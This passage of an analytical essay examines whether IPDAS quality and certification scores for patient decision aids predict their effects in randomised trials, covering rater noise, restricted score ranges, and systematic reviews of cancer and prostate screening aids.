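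Two problems from the earlier sections also apply here. The total score includes the two evaluation items, which give an aid credit for having done well in a trial, and the abstract does not mention removing them. It also does not mention adjusting for what patients knew without the aid, the variable that made the score's effect fade in Gentles and colleagues' joint regression. The 0.8 justifies running a proper test, but alone it is weak evidence that the total score predicts anything.

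The paper was published as *Toward Minimum Standards for Certifying Patient Decision Aids: A Modified Delphi Consensus Process*. The title no longer includes the words "correlation analysis", and the paper's abstract covers only the vote. Neither abstract gives the details needed to judge the correlation, such as the other four coefficients and the number of aids used to calculate each. The old title still appeared for a while in other people's reference lists, including the one in Durand and colleagues' paper.

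The criteria also changed, from 45 items in 2011, 11 of them for certification, to 44 in the published version, 10 of them for certification. The other two classes kept the same number of items. Of the original 47 items, only the one on limiting framing effects is missing from the final list. The simplest explanation is that it was the eleventh certification criterion and the group dropped it after the conference. If so, the standards lost one of the few pass-or-fail items that dealt with how a patient might misread a number.

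### What the voters meant by harmful bias

Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, describe how the vote led to three classes of criteria. The voters, who all had experience with decision aids or shared decision-making, rated the items by risk of harmful bias. Eleven experts then sorted the items using the votes, the voters' comments, the importance ratings from the original IPDAS vote, and feedback from four trained raters. The paper does not list trial results or the 2011 correlations among the information they used.

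"Harmful bias" is easiest to understand from a later paper by some of the same researchers. In *How to ensure the quality and safety of patient decision aids*, a draft written for the US National Quality Forum, Elwyn, Durand and Scalia (2016) worry about information that pushes patients towards or away from the option they would choose if informed by reliable sources. On that reading, a booklet on PSA testing is harmful if it leads a man to have a test he would have declined after a fair account.

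A rule that guards against such cases can be worth having even if it does not change the average gain in knowledge. Nobody asked the voters to forecast average effects, in this vote or in the 2006 one.

Version 5.0 relies on the same kind of judgement. According to the IPDAS policy brief, 66% of each of the four voter groups had to agree that a change was important, and the essential criteria needed 66% agreement that they reduce the risk of harmful bias.

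### Thirty aids and three passes

Durand and colleagues applied the minimum standards to aids that had already been tested in randomised trials. The 2009 edition of the Cochrane review covered 45 aids. Their developers were asked for materials in November 2009, and the study included the first 30 English-language aids to arrive. The trials had to have measured one of the five outcomes used in the 2011 analysis, and all four raters had co-written the 2011 abstract, so the two studies probably share much of their material.

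These 30 aids would suit a test of whether quality scores predict trial results well. Each aid has trial results, and the scores range from 25 to 83, with a mean of 52. Many of the aids are older than the IPDAS checklist, so their developers could not have written them to fit it. Durand and colleagues wanted to find out whether existing aids could meet the standards, and they did not compare the scores with the trial results.

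The 30 published scores almost certainly cover only the IPDASi quality criteria and leave out the qualifying and certification items. A treatment aid has 23 quality criteria and a screening aid has 28. Each is worth up to 3 points once the scale of 1 to 4 is shifted to start at zero, so the maximums are 69 and 84. Every published score is an exact multiple of half a point out of the relevant maximum. The back surgery aid's 75.36, for example, is 52 out of 69. They include the two evaluation items, which together can change a treatment aid's score by about 9 percentage points.

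Twenty-five of the 30 aids met all six qualifying criteria. Of the five that failed, four did not give the positive features of every option, and one, on colon cancer screening, failed four criteria. Cochrane had accepted all five as decision aids because its checklist has a single item on positive and negative features, which an aid can meet by covering either. Several of the five were tools for use during a consultation, where the clinician supplies part of the information. The researchers had asked for sample transcripts of these consultations but received a transcript for only one of the six consultation aids.

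Only three aids also met the certification criteria. They covered enlarged prostate, back surgery and ischaemic heart disease. All three came from the Informed Medical Decisions Foundation, which develops decision aids and partly funded the study. The funding agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence, and two other aids from the foundation did not meet the criteria.

The heart disease aid met the minimum standards with a quality score of 58.7, while eight aids with higher scores failed. One of these, on prenatal screening, did not qualify as a decision aid. A health system that bought only certified aids would have ended up with a rather different collection from one that bought the highest-scored aids.

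Certification was also a poor guide to whether an aid had taught patients anything. Twenty-five of the 30 aids had evidence of improving patients' knowledge, but only three of the 30 passed, so at least 22 of the 25 could not have been certified. An aid can therefore work without meeting the standards, and a strict certifier in 2009 would have rejected most of the aids behind the Cochrane review's good averages. Finding out whether the three that passed taught patients more than the others did would require comparing the size of the gains.

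### What it would take to pass

Most of the failures had little to do with what the aids told patients about their options. Twenty-five aids gave no update policy, 14 lacked citations, 12 did not state how uncertain the probabilities were, and 9 did not name their funder. Durand and colleagues worked out how many aids would pass if developers filled these gaps:

| Change | Aids that would pass | Share of the 30 |
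|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10% |
| Add the update policy, citations and funding source | 11 | 37% |
| Also state the uncertainty of the probabilities | 17 | 57% |

The first step would add eight aids without necessarily changing what patients read. The standards accept these three items in background documents, so a developer could put them in a separate file and leave the booklet as it was. The booklet's certification status would change, but its effect on knowledge in a new trial against the same comparison group should be the same, apart from chance.

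If the information did go into the booklet, it might still help some readers. A man who learns that a maker of PSA tests paid for his booklet may trust it less, and he may be right to. He could also learn from an update policy that the figures are old. But a standard knowledge test would probably not detect either benefit.

Stating uncertainty, by contrast, changes what the aid tells patients about the probabilities. A patient who takes in "between 2 and 6 in 100" has a more accurate picture of the evidence than one who reads "4 in 100". Whether a trial would detect that improvement depends on the questions it asks patients. If it asks only for the best estimate, a range might even make the right answer harder to remember. Stating uncertainty would allow six of the 30 aids to pass, but it would no longer affect whether they pass under version 5.0, which moves uncertainty to the enhancing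 criteria.

The gaps most likely to affect understanding were in the screening aids. Seven of the nine left out at least one of the four certification items on tests, and none of the seven would pass even with all the changes in the table. Five did not explain what happens in cases of *overdiagnosis*, when screening finds a condition that would never have caused trouble. Overdiagnosis is one of the main reasons a man might decline a PSA test, and explaining it takes new text in the aid itself. Because so few aids complied, Durand and colleagues considered these items less feasible for developers and suggested reviewing them. That is reasonable for a standard meant to be reachable, but how easily developers can meet a criterion is a poor guide to how much it matters to patients.

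### Content that nobody checks

Durand and colleagues could not assess whether the 30 aids were scientifically accurate, and they call the lack of any evidence appraisal a drawback of the IPDAS process. Trials don't always catch wrong content either. A hypothetical PSA booklet might say that screening saves 10 lives per 1,000 men when the best evidence supports only 1. If the knowledge test is based on the booklet, men who answer "10" are marked correct, and the trial reports a large gain in knowledge. The aid would do well on both the checklist and the trial because neither compares the booklet with the evidence. Accurate risk perception is a safer outcome, but only if whoever writes the questions checks the evidence independently of the booklet.

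Washington State's certification process tries to deal with this separately. As Elwyn, Durand and Scalia describe it, developers must submit a table of supporting evidence, and the medical director of the state's health agency may send an aid to an evidence-based practice centre for an outside opinion. The state can also withdraw a certificate if new findings make the content inaccurate. A certificate therefore carries more information than an IPDAS score, so a study of aids certified in Washington would not test the IPDAS criteria alone.

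### Raters who disagree

Scores also depend on who does the scoring. Durand and colleagues' four raters were all trained experts in the field, yet one scored aids 4.6 points lower than the four would have on average, and two others scored about 2.4 points higher. An aid scored by the two generous raters would get nearly 5 points more than an equally good aid scored by the other two. The published scores are supposed to correct for this, but they look like plain averages because they include exact half-points, which a correction would be unlikely to produce.

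Elwyn and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 6.6 points for IPDASi totals, assuming two raters with known habits. With one such rater, it rises to 9.4. If the raters' habits are unknown, it is 9.3 with two raters and 13.1 with one.

The figures 6.6 and 13.1 may be half-widths of confidence intervals rather than standard deviations. The paper's methods section refers to half-widths, and the 95% intervals it gives for the 30 aids in that study extend only about 7 points each way. A standard deviation of 6.6 would make them extend about 13. If the figures are half-widths, the standard deviations are about 3.4 and 6.7. On either reading, a score from a single unknown rater is about twice as noisy as a score from two known raters.

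Among the prostate screening aids in the 2009 study, for example, the Cardiff website Prosdex scored 62.5 and the Georgetown booklet scored 46.1. Suppose these are their true scores and one unknown rater rescores each aid. If 13.1 is a standard deviation, the booklet will score higher about one time in five. If it is a half-width, this will happen about one time in 25.

Noise of this kind weakens a score's correlation with trial results, and noise in the trial results weakens it further. The correlation to expect is

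observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the effect)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences. The score's reliability is 0.80, the intraclass correlation from the 2009 study. Trial results are noisy because each trial has a limited number of patients. Gentles and colleagues' I² of 71% for log odds ratios suggests a reliability of roughly 0.71 for these results.

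If the true correlation between quality and effect is 0.50, noise in the score alone brings the observed figure down to about 0.45. With noise in both measures, it becomes

0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.71) ≈ 0.38

A study with perfect measures would need about 29 trials for an 80% chance of finding a true correlation of 0.50 significant. At a correlation of 0.38, it would need about 53. With a single unknown rater for each aid, and true scores that vary about as much as those in the 2009 study, it would need about 56 trials if 13.1 is a half-width and about 95 if it is a standard deviation. Adding a second rater for each aid takes a few hours, far less work than running dozens of extra trials.

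By the same formula, even a score that tracked true effects perfectly would be expected to show a correlation of only about 0.75 in such data, or slightly over 0.80 if the raters are as consistent as the half-width reading implies. The 0.8 observed in 2011 is therefore about as high as a perfect predictor would be expected to reach. It is much more likely that the true relationship is weaker and the correlation came out high by chance in a sample of about eight aids. The evaluation items and differences in what patients already knew may also have raised it.

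Running the formula backwards corrects a correlation for noise in the scores, but it cannot remove confounding. If the probabilities score is as reliable as the total, the correction raises the simple correlation in Gentles and colleagues' 16 scored trials from 0.49 to 0.65. It also increases the width of the confidence interval, and whatever part of the 0.49 came from baseline knowledge, by the same factor.

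The intraclass correlation also doesn't detect errors that all raters share. Only six of Durand and colleagues' 30 aids came with supplementary material about their development, such as a transcript or a website. For the other 24, the raters had only the aid and the published articles. If an article doesn't mention that patients reviewed a draft, both raters will mark the item down, and they will agree even if the review took place. An old aid's quality score therefore partly measures how much its developers wrote up and kept.

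Some developers no longer had the original aid and could send another version, with a description of the main differences. In those cases, the scored version was not the one tested in the trial. Anyone correlating the 30 scores with the Cochrane effects would first have to identify these aids, then exclude them or score the version that patients used in the trial.

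## Reviews that look for what explains the differences between trials

Systematic reviews are well suited to testing whether IPDAS scores predict results, because the reviewers have already collected the trials and extracted their effects, and would only have to add a score for each aid. Several teams have looked for reasons why some aids have larger effects than others, and a few have scored aids too, but only two tests of whether the scores explain the differences appear to have been published up to 2026: the regression by Gentles and colleagues on one IPDASi dimension and the 2011 conference correlation.

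### Cancer decision aids in 2009 and 2014

O'Brien, Whelan and colleagues (2009), in *Are cancer-related decision aids effective?*, pooled 34 randomised trials, 22 on screening and 12 on prevention or treatment. Patients with an aid scored half a standard deviation higher on knowledge than patients under usual practice, which would be 10 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20. The team also used meta-regression to explore why results differed, and reported few differences between types of aid. IPDASi scores cannot have been among the predictors, because the review came out in February 2009 and the paper introducing IPDASi came out in March.

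Aids increased knowledge by 0.50 for both screening and treatment decisions, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the kind of decision makes no difference. Their 95% intervals were 0.27 to 0.73 and 0.31 to 0.70, which gives the difference between them an interval of about −0.30 to 0.30. One kind of aid could still be better than the other by more than half the average effect. The problem is clearer for decisional conflict. Aids reduced it significantly across all the trials together, but not in the screening trials or the treatment trials alone, most likely because each group was too small to show the effect.

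The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) then commissioned a larger review, which a team at Brown University finished in December 2014. The team wanted to know more than the average effect of decision aids. In the protocol, AHRQ's *Decision support tools for screening and treatment decisions in early cancer* (2013), they described the lack of evidence on which kinds of aid work better as "a very important gap".

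They planned a Bayesian random-effects analysis. It adds one term to the usual meta-regression line:

true effect in a trial = a + b × (feature of the aid) + remaining difference

The added term lets true effects vary even between aids that share the feature. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers first state how plausible they find different values of a and b, then update these judgements using the data. This gives a *credible interval*, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the starting assumptions are right. The Brown team liked this approach partly because it gives direct probabilities, such as the chance that one type of aid is best.

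They also expected to use *network meta-analysis*, which compares two kinds of aid through a shared comparison group. If booklets beat usual care by 10 points in some trials and websites beat it by 14 in others, the indirect estimate is that websites are 4 points better. Few trials had compared aids head to head, so most of the evidence would be indirect and, like any comparison across trials, observational.

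Most of the protocol's candidate modifiers were features a reviewer can find in a trial report. They included how comprehensive the aid was, whether it explicitly asked patients about their values, and whether it gave personal risk estimates or suggested a choice. The protocol also listed whether the aid was interactive, whether it came with counselling, and whether patients used it alone or with a clinician. IPDASi has an item much like the one about values, but the protocol did not list a total IPDAS score as a modifier.

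The team did use IPDAS when deciding which aids to include. Only fully developed aids were eligible, and if an aid did not meet all the IPDAS criteria or its stage of development was unclear, the team planned to check the Ottawa inventory of aids and the developers' documents. This probably excluded some aids that would have scored very low on development. The team also decided to report each risk-of-bias item for the trials separately instead of adding the items into a composite score, a caution that also suits IPDASi totals.

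The finished review covered 68 trials of decision aids with 25,337 participants. Aids raised knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.35). According to McMaster Optimal Aging's *Decision aids improve knowledge in people making decisions about cancer screening*, a summary of the review, this result is based on 38 trials with 12,484 people. Some trials supplied more than one comparison, for a total of 42. Across 28 comparisons, decisional conflict was 5.3 points lower with an aid on a 100-point scale (1.8 to 8.9). The reviewers found no evidence that the effects varied with the patient population, the aid's format, content or other attributes, or the trial's methods. They concluded that an aid's attributes do not appear to modify its effectiveness.

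Those two statements are not equivalent, and a rough calculation shows how large a difference the review could have missed. Suppose half of the 42 knowledge comparisons tested aids with a certain feature and half tested aids without it. The margin of error for the difference between two equal halves is about twice the margin for the overall average. The review's margin for the average is about 0.13, so its margin for this difference would be about 0.26, which is more than the average effect. If aids with the feature raised knowledge by 0.36 and aids without it by 0.10, the review would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. For decisional conflict, the margin would be about 7 points, compared with an average effect of 5.3.

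To show that a feature makes no important difference, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then find an interval that excludes it. The 2014 review probably had enough data to rule out very large differences between common kinds of aid. It provides no evidence about IPDAS totals because its analysis did not include them.

### Prostate screening aids with scores from 2 to 10

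Scores do appear in Riikonen, Guyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a review of 19 trials that randomised 12,781 men to a decision aid or usual care. The reviewers reduced IPDASi to ten criteria and gave an aid one point for each that it met. They could obtain 12 aids, which scored from 2 to 10 with a mean of 5.6. These are the pooled effects:

| Outcome | Trials | Effect of an aid compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval |
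|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge within a month (0 to 100) | 8 | 16.3 points higher | 3.5 to 28.9 |
| Knowledge within a month (share of correct answers) | 5 | Risk ratio 1.38 | 1.09 to 1.73 |
| Decisional conflict (0 to 100) | 6 | 4.2 points lower | 1.3 to 7.1 lower |
| Discussed screening with a clinician | 6 | Risk ratio 1.12 | 0.90 to 1.39 |
| Had the screening | 13 | Risk ratio 0.95 | 0.88 to 1.03 |

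After more than a month, the gain in knowledge was 5.5 points, but the interval (−0.5 to 11.5) includes zero. Riikonen and colleagues rated the evidence on decisional conflict as moderate and the rest as low. They saw no compelling reason for clinicians to use the existing aids.

The wide interval around the average gain of 16.3 points suggests that the results varied widely between trials. If the eight trials had about equal weight, their results must have had a standard deviation of roughly 15 points, nearly as large as the average gain. Differences between the trials' knowledge tests will account for some of that spread, but the quality of the aids could still explain much of it.

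Riikonen and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the differences between trials: whether the trial concealed the allocation of patients, whether the people collecting data knew who had received the aid, and how much data was missing. They expected larger effects in trials at high risk of bias, but none of the three factors explained the differences for any outcome. They used the IPDASi score only to describe the aids and did not test it as an explanation. The review therefore cannot show whether aids with poor scores are to blame for the modest results.

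The table lists the 12 trials that have a score, with some other features that a regression would have to deal with.

| Score (of 10) | Trial published | What the men received | Where the reviewers found the aid | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2013 | Leaflet | Trial report | High |
| 2 | 2012 | Booklet and telephone education | Trial report | High |
| 2 | 2006 | Video or booklet | Online | High |
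| 4 | 2012 | Video, leaflet and individual education | Trial report | Low |
| 4 (booklet), 6 (video) | 2004 | Booklet or video | Trial investigators | High |
| 5 | 2001 | Leaflet | Trial report | Low |
| 6 | 1999 | The same video, with a leaflet | Trial investigators | High |
| 7 | 2006 | Leaflet | Trial report | High |
| 7 | 2008 | Booklet | Online | Low |
| 9 | 2007 | Booklet or computer version | Trial investigators | High |
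| 9 | 2013 | Booklet or computer version | Online | High |
| 10 | 2010 | Booklet or computer version | Online | High |

Three of these trials measured satisfaction with the decision, and comparing their results with the aids' scores offers an illustration, though not a test. The trials of aids scoring 2 (published in 2006) and 6 (published in 1999) found no difference in satisfaction. The aid with the highest score, 9, did best. In its 2013 trial, 60.4% of men with the booklet and 52.2% of men with the computer version were highly satisfied after a month, compared with 45.5% under usual care. But that trial randomised 1,893 men, while the other two had 294 and 160, and a large trial is much more likely to detect a modest effect.

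The 2013 trial also compared the two versions directly. At one month, men given the booklet had higher odds of being highly satisfied than men given the computer version (odds ratio 1.38, 95% interval 1.07 to 1.77). Randomisation makes this a fair comparison, and the score cannot explain the difference because the reviewers gave a single score of 9 for both versions. By 13 months, the difference was no longer significant (1.24, 0.96 to 1.60). Satisfaction is also a poor measure of a decision aid, because patients with low expectations are easily satisfied.

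A regression on these 12 trials would be hard to interpret even with every effect available. All three trials that included a computer version have scores of 9 or 10, and no other aid scored above 7, so if those three did better, nobody could tell whether the criteria they met or the medium was responsible. The men also differed between trials. Two of the three aids that scored 2 were for Black men in the United States, mostly immigrants in one trial, whose baseline knowledge may have differed from that of men in the other trials.

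Scores also differ by where the reviewers found the aid. The five aids from trial reports average 4.0, the three from investigators average 6.3, and the four from online searches average 7.0. These differences may be due to chance, but a short leaflet is easier to fit into a journal article than a long booklet and has less room to meet the criteria. An aid that is still online may also have improved since its trial.

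The aids hardly differed in the most basic information they gave. All 12 gave the aim of screening, 11 covered its effect on deaths, and 10 covered harms such as incontinence and erectile dysfunction. Only four gave the probability of a true negative result, and only two gave the likelihood of finding cancer with and without screening. Most of the variation in scores must therefore come from criteria other than the main benefits and harms. An aid with 5 points may serve a man about as well as one with 9 if he mainly needs to know whether screening saves lives and what treatment might do to him.

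There are also too few trials for a reliable regression. All six trials that measured whether men discussed screening tested an aid that has a score, but five of those scores were 6 or lower. A correlation across six trials has to exceed 0.81 to be significant. At most eight trials report knowledge on the 100-point scale, and even with eight, a true correlation of 0.50 would reach significance less than one time in four. Riikonen and colleagues were probably right not to run the regression. Their scores are still useful because other researchers could combine them with scores and results from other reviews.

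### Later reviews still leave the score out

Reviewers have kept finding large differences between trials since then. The 2026 meta-analysis *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* pooled 15 studies with 2,121 participants and found that aids raised cancer patients' knowledge by 0.91 standard deviations, with an I² of 95%. That average is four times the one in AHRQ's 2014 review and nearly twice the one in O'Brien and colleagues' review, so the estimated effect of cancer decision aids on knowledge depends heavily on which trials a review includes.

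The reviewers split the studies by delivery method and by type of cancer, and reported no clear evidence that either mattered. They say that the confidence intervals for delivery method overlap substantially, but the intervals for web-based aids and brochures don't overlap at all, since the first starts at 1.22 and the second ends at 0.87. The estimate for web-based aids, 2.43 standard deviations, is so large that a few unusual trials may be behind it, but it is still wrong to report that no difference was found.

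In *Impact of Decision Aids for Shared Decision-Making*, Sdinami, Conti and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies of aids for early breast cancer. They concluded that an aid's impact depends on its design and implementation, which is nearly the opposite of the 2014 reviewers' view. Knowledge results varied: of the eight studies that measured it, four found a significant gain, two found a small gain that was not significant and two found no effect. But the studies were too different to pool, so the team summarised the results in words. They also graded the quality of the studies but not of the aids. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not identify which aspects of design produce better results.

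Two other reviews had the same problem. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* (2016) reports an I² of 84% for knowledge across 18 studies. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Patient Decision Aids*, an IPDAS update on socially disadvantaged groups, Yen, Smith and colleagues could not determine which features worked best.

Whybrow, Webster and colleagues (2022) came closest to using IPDAS to explain differences between trials, but they used it to exclude aids that did not meet its standards. Their review, *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making*, pooled ten trials with 4,028 women who had a medical condition or a previous caesarean section.

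This is how the main analyses compare:

| Analysis | Outcome and number of trials | Explanation examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph-Williams and colleagues, 2011 | Accurate risk perception, probably about 8 aids | Total IPDASi score | Correlation of 0.8; no adjustment for baseline reported |
| Gentles and colleagues | Knowledge of probabilities, 16 | IPDASi probabilities score | Significant alone, not alongside the control event rate |
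| O’Brien and colleagues | Knowledge and other outcomes, 34 in all | Type of aid | Few differences |
| AHRQ's 2014 review | Knowledge, 38; decisional conflict, 28 comparisons | Population, attributes of the aid, trial methods | No evidence of modification |
| Riikonen and colleagues | Knowledge and other outcomes, 19 in all | Three sources of bias | None explained the differences |
| Whybrow and colleagues | Decisional conflict, 10 | Medical condition or previous caesarean | Larger effect with a medical condition |
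| *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* | Knowledge, 15 | Delivery method, type of cancer | No clear difference reported |

Only the first two rows involve an IPDASi score, and only the first involves the total. The analyses in the other five rows did not test the score, so they cannot show that it fails to predict results.

### How a narrow range hides a relation

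All ten aids in Whybrow and colleagues' review are labelled "IPDAS compliant", but their effects on decisional conflict range from no reduction to a reduction of 11 points. Some of this variation is due to chance, since the trial with the largest effect was small and its interval runs from 0.2 to 21.8 points. A new calculation from the published intervals gives an I² of about 60%, so more than half of the variation probably isn't due to chance.

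Some of the variation seems to come from differences in the women and the care they already had. Aids reduced decisional conflict by 6.6 points in women with medical conditions, who started with more conflict, and by 2.4 points in women with a previous caesarean. In the two trials with almost no effect (0.0 and 0.3 points), the comparison group already had support from a specialist birth clinic.

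These ten trials can't show how much meeting IPDAS standards matters, because the review contains no non-compliant aids for comparison. The compliant aids performed very differently from one another, but non-compliant aids could still be worse on average. If non-compliant aids increased decisional conflict by 10 points, for example, the results of these ten trials would be the same.

Usually the range of scores is narrow instead of zero, and the relation shrinks without disappearing. If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, the correlation in the narrower group is

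r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation across the full range and u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. If r is 0.50 and the spread of scores is half as large, r′ is about 0.28. Finding it with 80% probability would take about 100 trials instead of 29. Each extra point on the checklist would still do as much good as before, but there would be fewer points between the best and the worst aid.

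A stricter entry rule would make a correlation with scores harder to detect. The scores of Riikonen and colleagues' 12 aids have a standard deviation of 2.9. If a review admitted only aids with at least 5 points, seven would remain, and the standard deviation would fall to 1.8. A correlation of 0.50 across all 12 aids would shrink to about 0.34 among those seven, while the correlation needed for statistical significance would rise from 0.58 to 0.75.

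Reviews commonly exclude interventions that do not meet their definition of a decision aid. Riikonen and colleagues report that Ivlev and colleagues, who reviewed prostate screening aids a year earlier, excluded three trials for this reason. The later review gives scores for two of the three, 2 and 4. Both definitions are defensible, but the stricter one removed some of the low-scoring interventions, where any harm from poor quality should be easiest to see.

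The formula is too optimistic when developers have written the aids to the same standard, because the aids become more similar but raters don't become more consistent. At IPDASi's reliability of 0.80, noise from raters makes up a fifth of the variance in scores. If the standard deviation of the scores halves, their variance falls to a quarter, and the same amount of noise makes up four fifths of it. As more developers follow the checklist, new trials may therefore become less informative about whether following it helps.

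Reviewers often split aids into high-scoring and low-scoring groups when they study other features, because it is simple, but doing so with these scores loses more information. If scores are normally distributed, a split at the median lowers a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.40 and raises the number of trials needed from 29 to about 47. Durand and colleagues also point out that neither the IPDAS checklist nor IPDASi sets a threshold, so there is no agreed cutoff. Among Riikonen and colleagues' 12 aids, a cutoff of 5 points puts seven in the high-scoring group, a cutoff of 7 puts five there, and a cutoff of 8 puts three there. A team that chose among these cutoffs after seeing the trial results could get quite different answers.

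## Which features of a decision aid change its effect

A total score can predict trial results badly even if some of the features it counts matter a great deal. Suppose a checklist has ten criteria, like the one Riikonen and colleagues used, and half of all aids meet each criterion, independently of the others. If two criteria alone determined how much patients learned, the total would correlate with the effect at only about 0.45. If a third criterion did as much harm as each of those two did good, the correlation would drop to about 0.18. More careful rating would not raise either figure, so reviewers need to look at the features one at a time.

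### Detailed aids against simple ones

The 2014 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* pooled 19 trials that compared a detailed decision aid with a simpler one. Patients given the detailed aid scored 5.52 points higher out of 100 on knowledge (95% confidence interval 3.90 to 7.15), close to the 4 points reported in the 2001 edition. In the 2014 edition, patients given an aid scored 13.34 points higher than those given usual care, so the gain from making a simple aid more detailed seems to be about two fifths of the gain from providing an aid at all.

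On a test with 20 questions, 5.52 points is about one more correct answer, much like the gap between Schapira and VanRuiswyk's two pamphlets.

It is hard to know what produced the gain. In *Providing information about options in patient decision aids*, Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) counted an aid as more detailed if it gave information that the simple one lacked, even if it also had other extra components, so some of the gain could come from a diagram or an exercise. Readers of the detailed aid may also score higher because the knowledge tests can include questions that only their aid answered. Those readers did learn something, but the size of the gain then depends on how many such questions the researchers wrote.

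More detail does not always make a decision aid better. In one trial that Feldman-Stewart and colleagues reviewed, patients with low literacy received an aid with illustrations, simpler language and less information. They knew more afterwards than patients who received the standard information, and more of them reached the trial's threshold for an informed decision. The simpler aid would probably not have scored higher on IPDASi. Many of the 47 items give credit for extra information, and the only item on plain language is whether the aid reports a readability level.

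The 2017 reviewers removed 28 trials that compared detailed aids with simple ones. These trials may be the best data available on whether IPDASi scores predict results. Both groups in such a trial come from the same population and take the same test, so low baseline knowledge cannot make one aid look better than the other, as it could in Gentles and colleagues' regression. Raters could score both aids in each trial, and a regression could then show whether larger differences in score go with larger differences in knowledge. Counting how often the higher-scored aid leads to more knowledge would be less useful, because detailed aids hardly ever do worse on knowledge and would usually score higher just because they contain more.

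### Numbers, words and pictures

The 2011 Cochrane edition split 14 trials by how the aids expressed probabilities. Aids that used numbers nearly doubled the share of patients who perceived risks accurately (risk ratio 1.93, 95% interval 1.58 to 2.37, 11 trials). Aids that used words raised it by about a quarter (risk ratio 1.27, 95% interval 1.09 to 1.48, 3 trials). The first ratio is about 1.5 times the second (95% interval 1.2 to 2.0, calculated from the two intervals above).

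Only three trials used words, though, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways too. For instance, if their questions were easier, more patients would have answered correctly without an aid, which would limit how large the risk ratio could be.

Studies that compare ways of presenting a probability provide more direct support for numbers. In the IPDAS chapter *Presenting Probabilities*, Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2012) conclude that patients understand risks more accurately from numbers than from words, even though some prefer words. *Evidence-based risk communication*, a review of 91 studies, found that icon arrays (like the drawing of 100 men in the Milwaukee pamphlet) and bar graphs also improved patients' understanding.

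This research supports several items in IPDASi's probabilities dimension. One is that the aid should state which patients a probability applies to. Trevena and colleagues give an example of how patients can misunderstand a probability without that information. A doctor says that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, carries a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that 30 to 50 in 100 patients develop one. Some patients think it means that something will go wrong in 30% of their own sexual encounters. The research also supports the item on common denominators, since 1 in 100 and 2 in 100 are easier to compare than 1 in 100 and 1 in 50.

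Other items have weaker support. IPDASi gives marks for showing probabilities in more than one way, but giving both a frequency and a percentage seems to add nothing, while adding a picture often helps. It also gives marks for stating event rates as frequencies, though percentages may work better when patients compare two options. Evidence on conveying uncertainty is limited, and some people find uncertainty unpleasant to read about, though there is still an ethical case for telling them. A full mark for stating uncertainty adds as much to the dimension score as a full mark for using a common denominator, although the two are unlikely to affect what patients learn equally.

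### Features of computer-based aids

For many other features, the evidence comes from comparing different trials, as Syrowatka and colleagues did in *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*. They found 58 studies published up to 2013 and sorted what the aids offered into six features. Their meta-analyses used 26 randomised trials, of which 18 measured knowledge and 21 measured decisional conflict. On average, computer-based aids increased knowledge by 0.54 standard deviations and reduced decisional conflict by 0.35, compared with usual care or another aid.

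The team then compared trials of aids that had each feature with trials of aids that lacked it. The table gives the average improvement in standard deviations, so higher is better in both columns. Asterisks mark differences with P ≤ 0.05, and the last column compares each feature with the IPDASi items.

| Feature | Knowledge: with / without | Decisional conflict: with / without | Does IPDASi reward it? |
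|---|---|---|---|
| Content control (patients choose what to read) | 0.59 / 0.23* | 0.39 / 0.29 | Mostly not |
| – Clearer information, such as a glossary or extra diagrams | 0.65 / 0.24* | 0.46 / 0.23 | Partly |
| – Optional detail | 0.76 / 0.38* | 0.44 / 0.32 | No |
| – External resources, such as reference lists | 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.28 | Partly |
| – Navigation, such as menus or a search function | 0.47 / 0.59 | 0.22 / 0.42 | No |
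| Tailoring to the patient | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.52 | No |
| Patient narratives | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.17 / 0.46* | No |
| Exercises for clarifying values | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.36 / 0.36 | Yes |
| Feedback | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.39 | Mostly not |
| Social support | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.38 / 0.34 | Partly |

Content control, which lets users open optional detail, did best. A man using a PSA website might open a "learn more" section on biopsies, look up a term in the glossary or follow a link to a guideline. No IPDASi item covers optional detail, but some forms of it can earn points indirectly. A risk diagram can earn points for showing probabilities in a second way, and a reference list can earn them for citing evidence.

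Tailored aids and aids with patient stories did worse than the others. A tailored aid might show only the risks for a patient's age and diagnosis, or only the topics that interest them. Syrowatka and colleagues suggest that patients may distrust a personal risk estimate if they can't see how it was calculated, or if it leaves out something they think matters. Tailoring can also hide information that a patient needs. Stories may conflict with the statistics or draw attention to an unusual outcome. Trevena and colleagues also advise caution with stories, which can make people worse at recalling probabilities. They describe the evidence on tailored risk information as mixed.

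None of IPDASi's ten dimensions covers tailoring or stories, although the wider IPDAS criteria include extra ones for aids that use stories. If the differences in the table were causal, tailoring could lower an aid's effect on knowledge by about 0.3 standard deviations without changing its score. Exercises for clarifying values can raise an aid's IPDASi score, but they showed no advantage on either outcome. They are not mainly meant to teach facts, so this result is a poor reason to drop them.

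### How much weight these differences can bear

Syrowatka and colleagues rightly call their results "hypothesis-generating". They report 55 P values for features and types of feature. Seven are 0.05 or lower, and chance alone would produce about three. This is some evidence that features matter, but it doesn't show which of the seven differences are real. The comparisons also use the same trials, so they aren't independent.

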